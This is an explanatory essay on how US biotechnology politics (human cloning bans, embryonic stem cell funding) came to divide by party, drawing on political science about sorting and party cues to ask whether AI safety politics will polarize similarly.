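# How biotechnology politics polarized, and whether AI safety politics will follow

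## How a political issue comes to divide by party

Between 1997 and about 2010, legislatures in the United States and Europe had to decide what to do about new technologies such as human cloning, embryonic stem cells and genetically modified crops. At first, people's party membership did not reliably predict their positions. Opponents of abortion and feminists critical of the fertility industry, for example, wanted some of the same bans for different reasons. Only some of these disputes later came to divide the parties. Views on artificial intelligence (AI) were also not clearly divided by party when legislatures first took it up. American lawmaking on AI drew support from both parties between about 2017 and 2022, but Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) argue in *How New Issues Become Polarized* that opportunities for such agreement have since become fewer.

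Political scientists have long asked why only some issues split the parties, and they have partial answers. Most of their evidence comes from other subjects, such as abortion, climate change, welfare and vaccines.

### The technologies

The kind of cloning that alarmed legislators makes an embryo that is a genetic copy of an existing animal or person. A scientist removes the nucleus of an egg, which holds nearly all its DNA, replaces it with the nucleus of an ordinary body cell, and prompts the egg to divide as a fertilized egg would. Researchers at the Roslin Institute in Scotland used this method to produce Dolly the sheep, whose birth they announced in February 1997. With a human egg, the method could be used for reproductive cloning, which creates an embryo to bring about a birth, or for research cloning, which creates one to derive cells for study or treatment. Supporters of research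 cloning called it therapeutic cloning. The laboratory work is the same until someone either transfers the embryo to a womb or takes it apart, so a law against one use always raised the question of whether to ban the other.

Embryonic stem cells come from an embryo about five days old, which has a hundred or so cells. They can grow into any tissue of the body and keep multiplying in a dish, so researchers hoped to use them to study disease and eventually to replace damaged nerve, heart or pancreas cells. A team at the University of Wisconsin first isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998. Taking the cells destroys the embryo. The embryos usually came from fertility clinic patients who no longer needed them, so stem cell research did not require cloning.

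Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose genes scientists have altered directly, often by inserting a gene from another species. Farmers began planting them on a large scale in the mid-1990s. The two main traits were tolerance of a weedkiller, which lets a farmer spray a whole field and kill only the weeds, and toxicity to certain insects, which comes from a bacterial gene. People argued about food safety, effects on wild plants and insects, and how much of the seed supply a few companies should control, rather than about human embryos.

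Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies build these models by training a very large neural network, a program with billions of adjustable numbers, on huge amounts of text and other data, then training it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The same model can draft a contract, write software or work through a long job on a computer with little supervision. This breadth makes AI an unusual political issue, because a law about AI may really be a law about hiring, policing, schools or weapons. AI safety is only one part of the politics of AI. It covers the research and policy meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them.

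### Three changes that share a name

People use the word "polarization" for at least three different changes, and an issue can go through any one of them without the others.

Polarization, in the strict sense, is a widening distance between the positions of two political camps. Two parties polarize, for example, if both accept a five-year moratorium on some experiment and then one moves to a permanent ban and the other to public funding. Sorting occurs when people or politicians line up by party on an issue, which can happen without any change in the overall balance of opinion. Salience is an issue's weight in elections. It rises when more voters care enough about the issue to let it decide their vote and more candidates think it worth an advertisement.

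Polls on these issues are easy to misread because overall support can stay the same while the parties split. If 60% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans support a rule, there is no gap between the parties. If support later moves to 80% among Democrats and 40% among Republicans, the gap is 40 points, but overall support is still 60%, assuming the parties are the same size. A Republican legislator's vote for the rule, which used to please most Republican voters, now goes against most of them. A gap can also open while support rises in both parties. If support had instead risen from 60% in both to 90% among Democrats and 70% among Republicans, the gap would be 20 points.

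In his Hoover Institution essay *The Political Parties Have Sorted*, the political scientist Morris Fiorina illustrates the same distinction with an imaginary electorate of 300 people. He uses "polarization" to mean the disappearance of the middle.

| | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 70 liberals, 30 conservatives | 100 moderates | 30 liberals, 70 conservatives |
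| Polarization without sorting | 105 liberals, 45 conservatives | none | 45 liberals, 105 conservatives |
| Sorting without polarization | 100 liberals | 100 moderates | 100 conservatives |
| Both together | 150 liberals | none | 150 conservatives |

When this electorate polarizes without sorting, every moderate picks a side, but 30% of each party still dissents from its majority, the same share as before. When it sorts without polarizing, the numbers of liberals, moderates and conservatives stay the same, but there are no longer any conservative Democrats or liberal Republicans, who make unusual alliances possible.

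Fiorina himself concluded from American data running to about 2014 that the public had sorted but not polarized. That now looks incomplete. Part of the difficulty is measurement. If people with conservative views leave the Democratic Party, the distance between the average Democrat and the average Republican grows even though nobody has changed their mind. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by ignoring party labels. They used answers to 14 policy questions from the American National Election Studies, a survey run around each election, and had an algorithm split respondents into the two groups whose members answered most alike. They then measured the distance between the groups on a scale from 0 to 1. It rose 64%, from 0.22 in 1988 to 0.36 in 2024, with nearly all of the increase between 2008 and 2020.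 Over the same years, the people in each group also became more likely to identify with the party one would expect, so the public both sorted and polarized.

In those results, people with generally right-leaning opinions in 1988 did not necessarily hold a more restrictive view of abortion than people with left-leaning ones, but by 2024 they typically did. The same could happen with a question about embryos or AI that does not yet divide left from right.

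### Politicians first, voters later

Abortion also shows that sorting can be slow and partial. Since the 1970s the General Social Survey has asked Americans whether a woman should be able to obtain a legal abortion in each of six circumstances, from serious danger to her health to not wanting more children. The average respondent says yes to about four of the six, and Fiorina found little change over four decades. Delegates to the party conventions had begun to diverge before 1973, when the Supreme Court made abortion a constitutional right in *Roe v. Wade*, but Democratic and Republican voters did not start to separate until after 1992. By 2012 the Democratic platform amounted to something like support for legal abortion in all six circumstances, and the Republican platform to support in none. Democratic voters supported it in roughly 4.5 circumstances on average, and Republican voters in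 roughly 3.5.

Fiorina concludes from this and similar histories that the political class sorts first and the attentive public follows, and that the most active partisans sort furthest. In 2012, the share who said abortion should always be a matter of personal choice differed by about 20 points between weakly committed Democrats and Republicans and by about 40 points between strongly committed ones. The gap was wider still among donors and campaign workers. In 1980, all of these gaps were ten points or less. Polls of the general public may therefore be among the last places where a party divide on a new issue appears. Legislative votes, party platforms and donors' opinions should show it earlier.

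Many people's views on an issue never line up with their party's. In 2012, a quarter of strong Democrats would have banned abortion outright or allowed it only for rape, incest or danger to the woman's life, and about a fifth of strong Republicans would always have left the choice to the woman. Fiorina suggests they stay in their parties partly because most Americans find abortion much less important than activists do. A voter can disagree with a party for decades on an issue that isn't salient enough to decide their vote.

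Salience also matters because of issue ownership, the public's belief that one party handles an issue better. A party gains when voters go to the polls thinking about the issues it owns, so it has reason to keep talking about them, while its opponents have reason to change the subject or describe the issues differently. A new technology has no owner at first, but a party can come to own it once enough people see it as an instance of an issue the party already owns, such as protecting the unborn or regulating business.

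### How strong party cues are

Voters cannot follow their party on an issue until they know where it stands. A party cue is a signal of that position from the party's leaders or media. Cues save voters effort. Hardly anyone will read a bill about nuclear transfer in human eggs, but many people know whether they trust the senator who denounces it. Researchers agree that cues affect opinion but disagree considerably about how much.

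The best evidence for a large effect comes from Denmark. Slothuus and Bisgaard (2021), in *How Political Parties Shape Public Opinion in the Real World*, surveyed the same people five times in 2010 and 2011, hoping that a party would reverse its position on welfare during that time. Major parties, including the prime minister's, then did so on two issues, announcing a 50% cut to a widely used unemployment insurance scheme and later the abolition of a popular early retirement programme. Supporters of those parties moved around 15 percentage points towards the new position, compared with similar people whose party had not changed position. Many went from opposing the cuts to supporting them, even though they or their families might need the benefits.

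Skytte (2025), in *The effect of real-news party cues*, found by contrast that party cues had "mostly modest effects on policy opinions". He suspected that earlier experiments had exaggerated the effect by showing people bare, artificial statements such as "Republicans support this". So he took 70 articles about political proposals from real news coverage, prepared one version of each with party cues and one without, and tested them on representative samples totaling 12,177 Americans.

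These findings can be reconciled. Skytte measured how cues in a single article affect readers who also have the rest of the article to go on. Some of those readers may already have known where the parties stood, in which case the cues added nothing. The Danish voters saw their own leaders unexpectedly reverse position on a subject that mattered to them. A party divide over a new technology probably builds up from many weak cues like those Skytte tested, with an occasional strong one when a president or party leader takes a side. Denmark also has many parties and the United States has two, so the 15-point figure may not hold in the United States.

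Cues from the opposing party can also matter, by pushing voters away from the position that party supports. In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) asked why Republican voters have become so much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. They built a measure of scepticism from nearly 200 opinion polls taken between 1986 and 2014 and compared it with a computer analysis of news coverage. Scepticism among both Republicans and the wider public moved with cues from party leaders, especially Democrats. Because something else could explain that correlation, Merkley and Stecula also ran a survey experiment with about 3,000 Americans. Cues from Democrats made Republicans more sceptical, and the effect weakened when the cue came from both parties jointly. If that is right, Republican voters came to doubt the science partly because they saw Democrats championing it, and did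 not need Republican leaders to tell them to. This is a problem for any campaign whose first supporters come from one party.

*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* (2026) tests whether the partisan divide over vaccines comes from party leaders' cues or from one party's supporters being more receptive to false information. In a preregistered survey experiment, American adults read about a new vaccine. Some received plain information, some misinformation, and some misinformation followed by a correction attributed to either Democratic or Republican leaders. The misinformation made people think the vaccine was more harmful, and the size of this effect did not differ significantly between the parties. For both Democrats and Republicans, the correction helped only when it was attributed to their own party's leaders. The researchers conclude that years of messages from party leaders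 explain more of the divide than any difference in how the two sides process information.

That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, which shows what a cue can repair in one sitting but not what drove the parties apart in the 2010s. *Using Panel Data to Analyze Partisan Changes in Vaccine Opinions*, which follows the same Americans from 2016 to 2020, raises a problem: Republican leaders sent inconsistent messages about vaccines, so standard cue-taking cannot fully explain the shift among their voters. Some of the change may have come from people switching parties.

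People follow party cues less when they know about the policy itself. In an experiment described on a London School of Economics blog (LSE, 2019), Democrats favored either sales taxes or income taxes, depending on which their party supported, until researchers told them that sales taxes fall more heavily on the poor. *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information* (Tappin and Mckay, 2026) tested the effects of information and effort separately in two large experiments. Giving people information about a policy reduced the influence of party cues, but getting them to think harder without more information did not.

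The influence of party cues also depends on circumstances. Druckman, Peterson and Slothuus (2013), in *How Elite Partisan Polarization Affects Public Opinion Formation*, found that when people see the parties as far apart, party endorsements influence them more and substantive arguments influence them less. Robison, in *Partisan Influence in Suspicious Times*, found in three survey experiments that cues lose much of their force when people learn that the party took its position because of lobbyists and campaign donors. Most voters know little about a new technology, so party cues can do much to shape their views of it. But if rich companies are behind the technology, voters may also come to suspect that their party's position was bought, which would weaken those cues.

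### Four questions to put to each case

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff address what makes leaders take sides in the first place on a subject with no party history. They developed their account from a survey of state legislators and case studies of early state AI laws, but the reasoning applies to any new issue. At the start, nobody has settled what the problem is, coalitions are loose, and legislators have no established cue to follow. Jacobson and colleagues name four features of the debate, which they call partisan triggers, that can make such an issue partisan. Each can also calm a dispute, depending on how the people involved handle it. The four triggers can be put as questions.

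- How do people define the problem? If legislators treat a technology as something new, old loyalties may stay asleep. If they see it as making an existing problem worse, or as solving one, they bring along the quarrels they already have about that problem. AI in the courts can be a cure for human inefficiency or a new source of bias.
- Which tool does someone propose? Two legislators who agree about a danger may part company over a tax, a new agency or a sweeping set of rights, because each of these touches a standing commitment about the size of government. A study commission rarely has that effect.
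- Who takes part? Academics whom both parties find credible can help to hold support together. Civil rights groups or technology executives, whom legislators associate with one side, can provoke the other side to organize.
- In which policy area does the issue end up? Political scientists speak of a policy subsystem, meaning the legislators, officials and interest groups who regularly deal with one field, along with their habitual ways of seeing its problems and their favourite remedies. Criminal justice is one subsystem and education another, and some are far more partisan than others. Earlier research that Jacobson and colleagues review found local officials of both parties in favour of using AI to plan for natural disasters, while state action on AI and consumer protection divided by party.

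The last question leads to the paper's most original idea, subsystem shopping. An advocate with a new and ambiguous issue can choose which existing policy area to attach it to, and will look for the one with the most favourable politics. Political scientists already used the term venue shopping for the choice of an institution, as when a campaigner who expects to lose in Congress goes to a court or a state legislature. In subsystem shopping, the advocate chooses the policy area, and the institution may stay the same. The same legislature might consider a bill on hiring software as labour law, civil rights law or business regulation, and different people would attend each hearing. Opponents can also shop for a policy area, and AI is broad enough to fit many of them.

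The triggers are more useful as a checklist than for prediction. They overlap, since whoever defines the problem has often largely chosen the policy area, and the scheme offers no way to know in advance which of the four will occur. Voters also don't always divide the way an area's history would suggest. Democrats trust the police less than Republicans do, but in survey research that Jacobson and colleagues cite, Democrats were more willing to support police use of AI to predict crime.

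## The left-right campaign to ban human cloning in the United States

Around 2000, nearly everyone in American politics opposed the birth of cloned children, but Congress passed no law against it. Respondents to a May 2002 Gallup poll opposed cloning intended to produce a birth by 90% to 8%, according to *U.S. Senate Braces for Historic Votes on Human Cloning* (2002), an article in NRL News, the newspaper of the anti-abortion National Right to Life Committee. The House of Representatives twice passed a ban, with votes from both the religious right and the left. But any ban also had to deal with research cloning, and opponents of cloned births disagreed about that.

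*Human Cloning* (Johnson and Williams 2004), a briefing for members of Congress, covers the early history. Eight days after the announcement of Dolly in 1997, President Bill Clinton barred the use of federal money for human cloning and asked private laboratories to hold off. In January 1998 a Chicago scientist, Richard Seed, said he intended to clone a human, and members of Congress introduced bills to ban or suspend the practice. Medical organizations, the biotechnology industry and many scientists opposed the bills, and none became law.

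By 2001 a fertility doctor in Rome and a partner in Kentucky were talking openly about cloning babies for infertile couples. So was Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelians, a sect that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to researchers that it already had authority over any attempt to clone a person. Supporters of a ban replied that nobody had tested this authority in court, and that the agency could regulate cloning but not forbid it.

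### What the House voted on

The bill that passed the House in 2001 came from Dave Weldon, a Florida Republican, and Bart Stupak, a Michigan Democrat. The text, printed in the Congressional Record (2001), defined cloning as using nuclear transfer to produce a living organism, "at any stage of development", that is genetically almost identical to an existing or past human. A one-celled embryo counted, so the bill covered research cloning as well as reproductive cloning. Offenders would have faced up to ten years in prison, and those who profited would have faced a civil penalty of at least $1 million. The bill also banned importing any product derived from a cloned embryo, which would have kept American patients from buying a foreign treatment made that way.

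James Greenwood, a Pennsylvania Republican, offered a substitute that would have banned only reproductive cloning. For years, Congress continued to choose between a total ban like Weldon's and a narrow ban like Greenwood's in various bills.

Much of the House debate was about whether a narrow ban could work. James Sensenbrenner, the Wisconsin Republican who led the case for the Weldon bill, argued that laboratories would stockpile cloned embryos, that transferring one to a womb was easy and private, and that the government could not then prevent a birth. Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, answered that this meant banning research because somebody might later break a different law. She said the same reasoning would require Congress to ban petri dishes too.

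The two sides also disagreed about whether a patient's body would accept cells from a cloned embryo. Supporters of research cloning hoped to grow cells with the patient's own genes, which the immune system would accept. Sensenbrenner cited testimony from Leon Kass, a bioethicist at the University of Chicago, that a clone is not an exact copy of the donor and that the body would still reject its cells. Nobody had yet derived stem cells from a cloned human embryo, so neither side could prove its claim.

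The House rejected the narrow ban and passed the total one on July 31, 2001, and again on February 27, 2003. In June 2007, when Democrats controlled the House, it voted on only a narrow ban. The bill was considered under a fast procedure that requires two-thirds support, but it did not get even a simple majority.

| House vote (for–against) | Republicans | Democrats | All members |
|---|---|---|---|
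| Total ban, 2001 | 200–19 | 63–143 | 265–162 |
| Total ban, 2003 | 198–16 | 42–139 | 241–155 |
| Narrow ban, 2001 | 25–194 | 153–53 | 178–249 |
| Narrow ban, 2007 | 14–182 | 190–31 | 204–213 |

The overall figures for 2001 and 2003 come from the Congressional Record and Congressional Record (2003), and they include independents. The party figures for 2001 are derived from the members' names in the Congressional Record and in Human Life Action's *Human Cloning Ban*, an anti-abortion scorecard. The party figures for the later votes come from ProPublica's *House Vote 39* and *House Vote 439*. The table omits a second defeat for Greenwood's substitute, by 174–231 in 2003, which is recorded in Human Life Action's *Human Cloning Prohibition Act*.

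### Allies with different reasons

The total ban's supporters in 2001 included people who agreed on little else. Fox News reported that Tom DeLay and Dick Armey, conservative Republicans from Texas, had voted the same way as Bernie Sanders, the socialist independent from Vermont, and David Bonior, a liberal Democrat from Michigan. In the Washington Examiner article *Strange Clonefellows*, Wesley Smith, a conservative opponent of cloning, counted 21 supporters whose voting records were at least 75% favourable to abortion rights.

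Outside Congress, the Catholic bishops, the Southern Baptist Convention's ethics commission and the National Right to Life Committee wanted a total ban. Cloning's opponents on the left included Judy Norsigian, co-author of the feminist health manual *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, and Brent Blackwelder of the environmental group Friends of the Earth, according to Christianity Today's *Biotech Backlash*. Norsigian told Congress that opposing cloning "in no way diminishes" support for abortion rights. *Odd-Couple Pairing in US Cloning Debate* (Abate, 2001) quoted Claire Nader, chair of the Council for Responsible Genetics, as saying the dispute was not "a matter of left or right".

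On January 23, 2002, 67 prominent progressives (68 by Smith's count) published a statement supporting legislation against the cloning of human embryos. The signers included the novelist Norman Mailer, the sociologist Todd Gitlin, Norsigian, and Susan Yanow, who directed the Abortion Access Project. Jeremy Rifkin, a long-standing critic of the biotechnology industry, also signed and explained the left's reasons in The Nation's *Fusion Biopolitics*. Research cloning needs a large supply of human eggs, and Rifkin and his allies feared that a market in eggs would tempt women into risky hormone treatment and surgery. They objected to companies owning patents on cloned embryos. They also thought cloning would turn children into products made to specification and bought, opening the way to what they called commercial eugenics.

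Religious conservatives considered the embryo a human life, so to them research cloning, which destroys it, was at least as bad as reproductive cloning. Their reasons overlapped with the left's. National Catholic Register's *Senate Gearing Up for a Battle Over Human Cloning* reported that Richard Doerflinger, a spokesman for the Catholic bishops, also warned about the risks to women of harvesting eggs. Rifkin argued that both sides valued life for its own sake and rejected a purely utilitarian view of it.

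But these reasons don't all support the same law. Strict limits on paying for eggs would address some of the feminist concerns, and a change to patent law would address the complaint about ownership. Neither would satisfy someone who believes the embryo is a person. The campaign's left-wing members therefore had more room to compromise than their allies on the right.

Their opponents, who defended research cloning, included most Democrats, the biotechnology industry, patient groups and some people on the right. Orrin Hatch, a Republican senator from Utah, joined them in April 2002. Weiss (2002), in *Cloning Creates Odd Bedfellows*, noted that George Keyworth, a former adviser to Ronald Reagan, opposed a ban on research cloning, and that women's health groups had split.

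### The Senate in 2002

In November 2001 a Massachusetts company, Advanced Cell Technology, announced that it had cloned human embryos, though none got beyond six cells. Republican senators responded by adding a six-month moratorium on all human cloning, along with a plan to drill for oil in the Arctic, to a bill about railroad workers' pensions. Ending debate on a bill takes 60 of the Senate's 100 votes, so a minority can usually keep it from coming to a vote. The Republicans gave up when they could not find 60 votes, according to BioCentury's *Senate cloning vote deferred* (2001). The Senate then voted 94–1 against forcing a vote, as California Healthline's *Senate Votes To Delay Human Cloning Debate Until January* reported.

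By the spring of 2002 there were two main bills. Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the total ban. Hatch and his fellow Republican Arlen Specter joined the Democrats Dianne Feinstein and Edward Kennedy in backing a narrower ban. President George W. Bush endorsed Brownback's bill on April 10, and 40 Nobel laureates opposed it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In June, NRL News conceded that neither side had 60 votes.

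Tom Daschle, the Democratic majority leader, offered a vote on both bills, with the total ban first, but Brownback refused. California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon* explained that he feared senators who had voted for his bill would turn to the narrow ban after his failed, just to pass something. Brownback said he would accept Daschle's order if senators could amend the narrow bill, and Daschle turned that down.

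Brownback then tried to attach a ban on patenting cloned human life to a terrorism insurance bill. The Women's Congressional Policy Institute's *Cloning Amendment Thwarted in Senate* recounts that the Senate voted 65–31 on June 18 to end debate on the bill, and that the amendment fell because it was unrelated to insurance. Brownback and Hatch each introduced a new bill in 2003. In 2005, a total ban still seemed to lack the votes in the Senate.

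### Three options and sixty votes

Congress could pass a total ban, a narrow ban or no law. The outcome depended on how each camp ranked the two options it liked less.

| Camp | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-abortion organizations | Total ban | No law | Narrow ban |
| Most supporters of research cloning | Narrow ban | No law | Total ban |
| Legislators who wanted any ban they could get | One ban | The other ban | No law |
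| Left-wing critics of biotechnology | Total ban | Unclear | Unclear |

Suppose that some senators share the anti-abortion organizations' ranking and would vote against a narrow ban, others share the research supporters' ranking and would vote against a total ban, and the rest would vote for either ban over no law. Each bill needs 60 votes, so 41 opponents can block it. If each of the first two groups has at least 41 senators, neither bill passes, even if all 100 senators want to prevent cloned births.

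The National Right to Life Committee wrote to senators on June 6, 2002, that it considered the narrow ban "far worse than no legislation at all". It argued that such a law would let scientists clone as many embryos as they liked and require federal agents to make sure that none survived. The committee said it would count any vote for the narrow bill, even a procedural vote to end debate, against a senator.

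The Bush administration took a similar position. Tommy Thompson, the health secretary, said he would recommend a veto of any bill that allowed research cloning. The Justice Department added that such a law would be hard to enforce, because a cloned embryo looks the same as one from ordinary fertility treatment, and an agent could watch an illegal transfer without recognizing it. The 2007 vote shows that elected Republicans also preferred no ban to a narrow one. Those were the only two options, and 182 of the 196 Republicans who voted opposed the narrow ban, though a few may have objected only to the fast procedure.

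Research supporters had faced the opposite choice in 2001. After the narrow ban failed that day, the only question left was whether to pass the total ban. Of the 178 members who had voted for the narrow ban, 158 voted against the total one and 20 voted for it. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the 2007 vote, because members could expect the Senate to consider the issue too. Still, John Conyers, the Michigan Democrat who led the opposition, had called the Weldon bill half right and half wrong, and most of his side voted against it rather than accept the part they opposed.

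Daschle and Brownback fought over the order of voting because some legislators were willing to vote for both bills, as 20 had in the House. The House voted on the total ban last, so that ban gained the votes of members who wanted some ban and had just seen the narrow one fail. Under Daschle's plan, the Senate would have voted on the narrow ban last, and the narrow ban would have gained votes in the same way. Brownback evidently doubted that all his supporters agreed with the National Right to Life Committee that having no law was better than having a narrow one.

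The left-wing critics' statement backed a total ban, and Rifkin's article did not indicate what compromise they would have accepted. Their willingness to compromise made little difference because they had few votes in Congress.

The 60-vote rule was enough to cause the stalemate, but it would probably have happened anyway. Daschle believed that a majority of senators preferred the narrow ban, while the House had passed the total ban and the president was likely to veto anything less. Public opinion cannot explain the result either. In the same Gallup poll, respondents disapproved of cloning embryos for medical research by 61% to 34%, so the total ban was the popular choice on that wording.

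The deadlock also lasted because both camps could tolerate having no law. Federal money already couldn't be used for human cloning, the FDA claimed authority over privately funded attempts, and cloning was very hard to do. Dolly was the one success in 277 attempts. In December 2002 Clonaid announced the birth of a cloned girl, but it never produced evidence. The claim had not persuaded either side to accept the other's bill when the House voted again two months later.

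A temporary halt might have been a compromise. In July 2002, all members of Bush's council on bioethics, led by Kass, opposed reproductive cloning, and a 10–7 majority recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Johnson and Williams report that nine members had voted in June to allow the research under regulation, but two of them then switched to the moratorium to allow more time for discussion, although they saw no ethical problem with the research. Congress did not adopt the moratorium.

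The United Nations had been deadlocked over the same distinction, but on March 8, 2005, the General Assembly voted 84–34 for a declaration asking governments to ban every kind of human cloning "inasmuch as" it conflicts with human dignity and the protection of human life. *The Embryo Wars*, published in The New Atlantis, pointed out that "inasmuch as" can mean either "because" or "to the extent that", and a government that took the second meaning could go on allowing research cloning. The declaration was also not binding. Even so, governments that wanted to protect research cloning treated it as a defeat, and *The Embryo Wars*, which opposed such research, gladly called it a victory.

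### What the alliance cost the left

Joining the campaign hurt its left-wing members more than its right-wing members. In 2006 Jennifer Lahl, who directed the Center for Bioethics and Culture Network, interviewed two of the left-wing members, the historian Tina Stevens and the medical sociologist Diane Beeson. Both supported abortion rights and opposed cloning human embryos. Stevens said that associating too closely with the religious right could mean losing "credibility capital". During the 2004 campaign over California's Proposition 71, a ballot measure to fund stem cell research, reporters found it hard to believe that she and Beeson were pro-choice, and implied that they were a front for religious conservatives.

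Beeson was more disappointed in other feminists. Many agreed with her in private, she said, but would not say so publicly, because looking like allies of the anti-abortion movement could damage their reputations, their careers or their organizations' funding. They also worried that any limit on what scientists could do to an embryo would imply that embryos had rights, at a time when abortion rights already looked insecure. Beeson knew that some of her new allies thought they were using her.

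These are two people's recollections, but other groups had similar complaints. In a 2002 page on media coverage, the Center for Genetics and Society objected that most newspaper stories about "strange bedfellows" had failed to explain how different the two sides' concerns were. Conservatives had no equivalent problem, because an abortion opponent who stood beside Norsigian was still opposing the destruction of embryos, as their own side expected.

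In Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff's terms, the campaign's left-wing members tried to place cloning in the policy areas of women's health and corporate power, but it ended up in abortion politics. The National Right to Life Committee's promise to count votes helped put it there, and so did defenders of abortion rights who saw any protection for embryos as a threat.

### Rifkin's prediction

Rifkin expected the alliance to last. He wrote in 2002 that social conservatives would increasingly break with free-market libertarians over biotechnology, and left-wing activists with social democratic parties. Adam Wolfson, who edited the conservative journal *The Public Interest*, had also spoken in 2001 of "an emerging coalition" that could change the political landscape.

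In the House, by contrast, the share of voting Democrats who supported a total ban fell from 31% in 2001 to 23% in 2003, while Republican support stayed just above 90%. Absences account for part of the drop, since seven Democrats who had voted for the ban in 2001 missed the 2003 vote. But ten others switched from yes to no, and only one, John Dingell of Michigan, switched from no to yes. Eight of the ten had voted for both the narrow and the total ban in 2001, so the Democrats most willing to accept any ban were joining their party's majority. On the narrow ban, the gap between the parties grew from 63 points in 2001 to 79 in 2007. Some of that growth reflects new members, and the two votes are not fully comparable because the 2001 vote was a choice between two bans rather than between a ban and nothing. Even allowing for that, the House was dividing by party over cloning, although Rifkin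 had expected the issue to cut across party lines.

Darnovsky (2010), in *Moral Questions of an Altogether Different Kind*, largely blames the campaign's failure on the fight over federal funding for stem cell research. Marcy Darnovsky was a leader of the Center for Genetics and Society, so she was writing about her own side. In her account, the funding fight kept attention on the moral status of the embryo and obscured every other concern. Liberals came to see themselves as the pro-science side and any moral objection to biotechnology as religious. Women's health advocates kept warning about egg harvesting but were mostly ignored.

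That explanation is plausible but probably incomplete. Nearly 70% of voting House Democrats had already opposed the total ban in July 2001, nine days before Bush announced his policy on stem cell funding. The alliance had never included more than a minority of Democrats, and the funding fight made that minority harder to hold together.

Rifkin was right that people's views on biotechnology often differ from their party's. Darnovsky makes the same point, citing Hatch and Nancy Reagan, who both supported embryonic stem cell research. Opposition to cloned births also persisted in both parties. Darnovsky writes that in 2002 the Planned Parenthood Federation of America nearly endorsed reproductive cloning as a matter of reproductive choice, but decided to oppose it. When President Barack Obama lifted Bush's limits on stem cell funding in 2009, he called reproductive cloning "profoundly wrong".

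## The fight over federal money for embryonic stem cells

Unlike cloning, embryonic stem cells became an election issue. President Bush set the policy in a televised speech, his opponent in the next election campaigned against it, and Bush later used the first veto of his presidency to defend it. Yet more Republicans in Congress broke with their party over stem cells than over cloning. The law at stake was also milder, since it concerned whether taxpayers should pay for research that depended on destroying embryos. Nobody made a serious federal proposal to forbid scientists to destroy them.

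The left-wing critics who had joined the campaign against cloning had much less reason to join the fight against stem cell funding. Fertility clinics already held hundreds of thousands of frozen embryos, so researchers did not need to buy eggs or put more women through surgery. That left the opposition mostly to people who objected to destroying any embryo. They had a model to follow, because Congress had barred most federal spending on abortion since 1976.

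### The budget rider and Bush's compromise

The first restriction came before anyone had isolated human embryonic stem cells. In December 1994 an advisory committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, discussed a proposal to fund research on human embryos. *The Stem Cell Debates*, a history from The New Atlantis that is critical of embryo research, recounts that committee members worried about the newly elected Republican majority in Congress. One suggested finding out which members of Congress had sick relatives, then visiting those members to talk about the illnesses.

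Congress added a rider, or extra provision, to the health department's 1996 budget. It forbids the department to spend money on creating human embryos for research or on research that destroys them. The rider is usually called the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, after two House Republicans, Jay Dickey of Arkansas and Roger Wicker of Mississippi. A rider expires with the budget it belongs to, but Congress has renewed this one every year since, under both Republican and Democratic majorities.

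After the Wisconsin team isolated human embryonic stem cells in 1998, the department's lawyers concluded that the rider did not bar federal funding for work on the cells, because a stem cell is not an embryo, as long as private money had paid for extracting them. NIH imposed a moratorium in January 1999 while it wrote rules. It lifted the moratorium in August 2000 after reviewing about 50,000 public comments, according to The Scientist's *NIH Lifts Stem Cell Funding Ban, Issues Guidelines*. But it had not awarded any grants under the rules when Bush took office and put the rules under review.

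Bush announced his own policy on August 9, 2001. Federal money could support research on embryonic stem cell lines that already existed that day, but not on any derived later. A cell line is a population of cells that descend from one embryo and keep dividing in the laboratory, so scientists can share them. Bush reasoned that the embryos behind the existing lines were already dead, and that limiting money to those lines would give nobody a reason to destroy more. He said more than 60 lines existed, but only 21 turned out to be usable.

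Bush's policy gave something to both sides. Under it, NIH funded research on human embryonic stem cells for the first time, spending $294 million. But the fixed cutoff date for eligible cell lines restricted researchers more each year, as privately funded laboratories derived newer lines that could not be studied with federal grants.

### An election issue

John Kerry, the Democratic nominee for president in 2004, made stem cells a prominent part of his campaign. In one radio address he called Bush's policy a "far-reaching ban on stem cell research" and used the word "ban" three more times. The New Atlantis complains that this was false, and strictly it was, since companies, charities and states could still fund research on any line. Arthur Caplan, a bioethicist at the University of Pennsylvania, defended the word, arguing that refusing federal money for newer lines was a ban. He had a point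 about universities, where many laboratories depended on NIH grants and had to keep federally funded equipment away from work on the newer lines.

On the day Kerry lost, California voters approved Proposition 71 by about 59% to 41%. It authorized $3 billion in state bonds for stem cell research and created an agency to distribute the money. It also allowed grants for research cloning, which made egg harvesting an issue again, and some feminists opposed the measure. Arnold Schwarzenegger, the state's Republican governor, supported it. Two years later, the US Senate voted for wider federal funding. In *A Statement from Robert Klein* (Klein, 2006), the new agency's chairman presented that vote as a complement to California's decision.

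Supporters of funding talked about patients and promised far too much. Kerry's running mate, John Edwards, said that if Kerry won, "people like Christopher Reeve", an actor paralysed in a riding accident, "are going to walk". In 2007 the Republican senator Arlen Specter said the cells had "the potential to conquer all known maladies". During that year's Senate debate, senators repeatedly described the illnesses of relatives and constituents, much as the NIH adviser had planned in 1994. One wondered whether earlier research would have spared his mother from Alzheimer's disease, though nobody had shown that stem cells could treat it.

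Opponents also exaggerated. In *U.S. Senate approves stem cell bills*, Agres quoted an opponent who claimed that adult or umbilical cord blood stem cells had already provided a proven cure for "every disease save ALS", a fatal nerve disorder.

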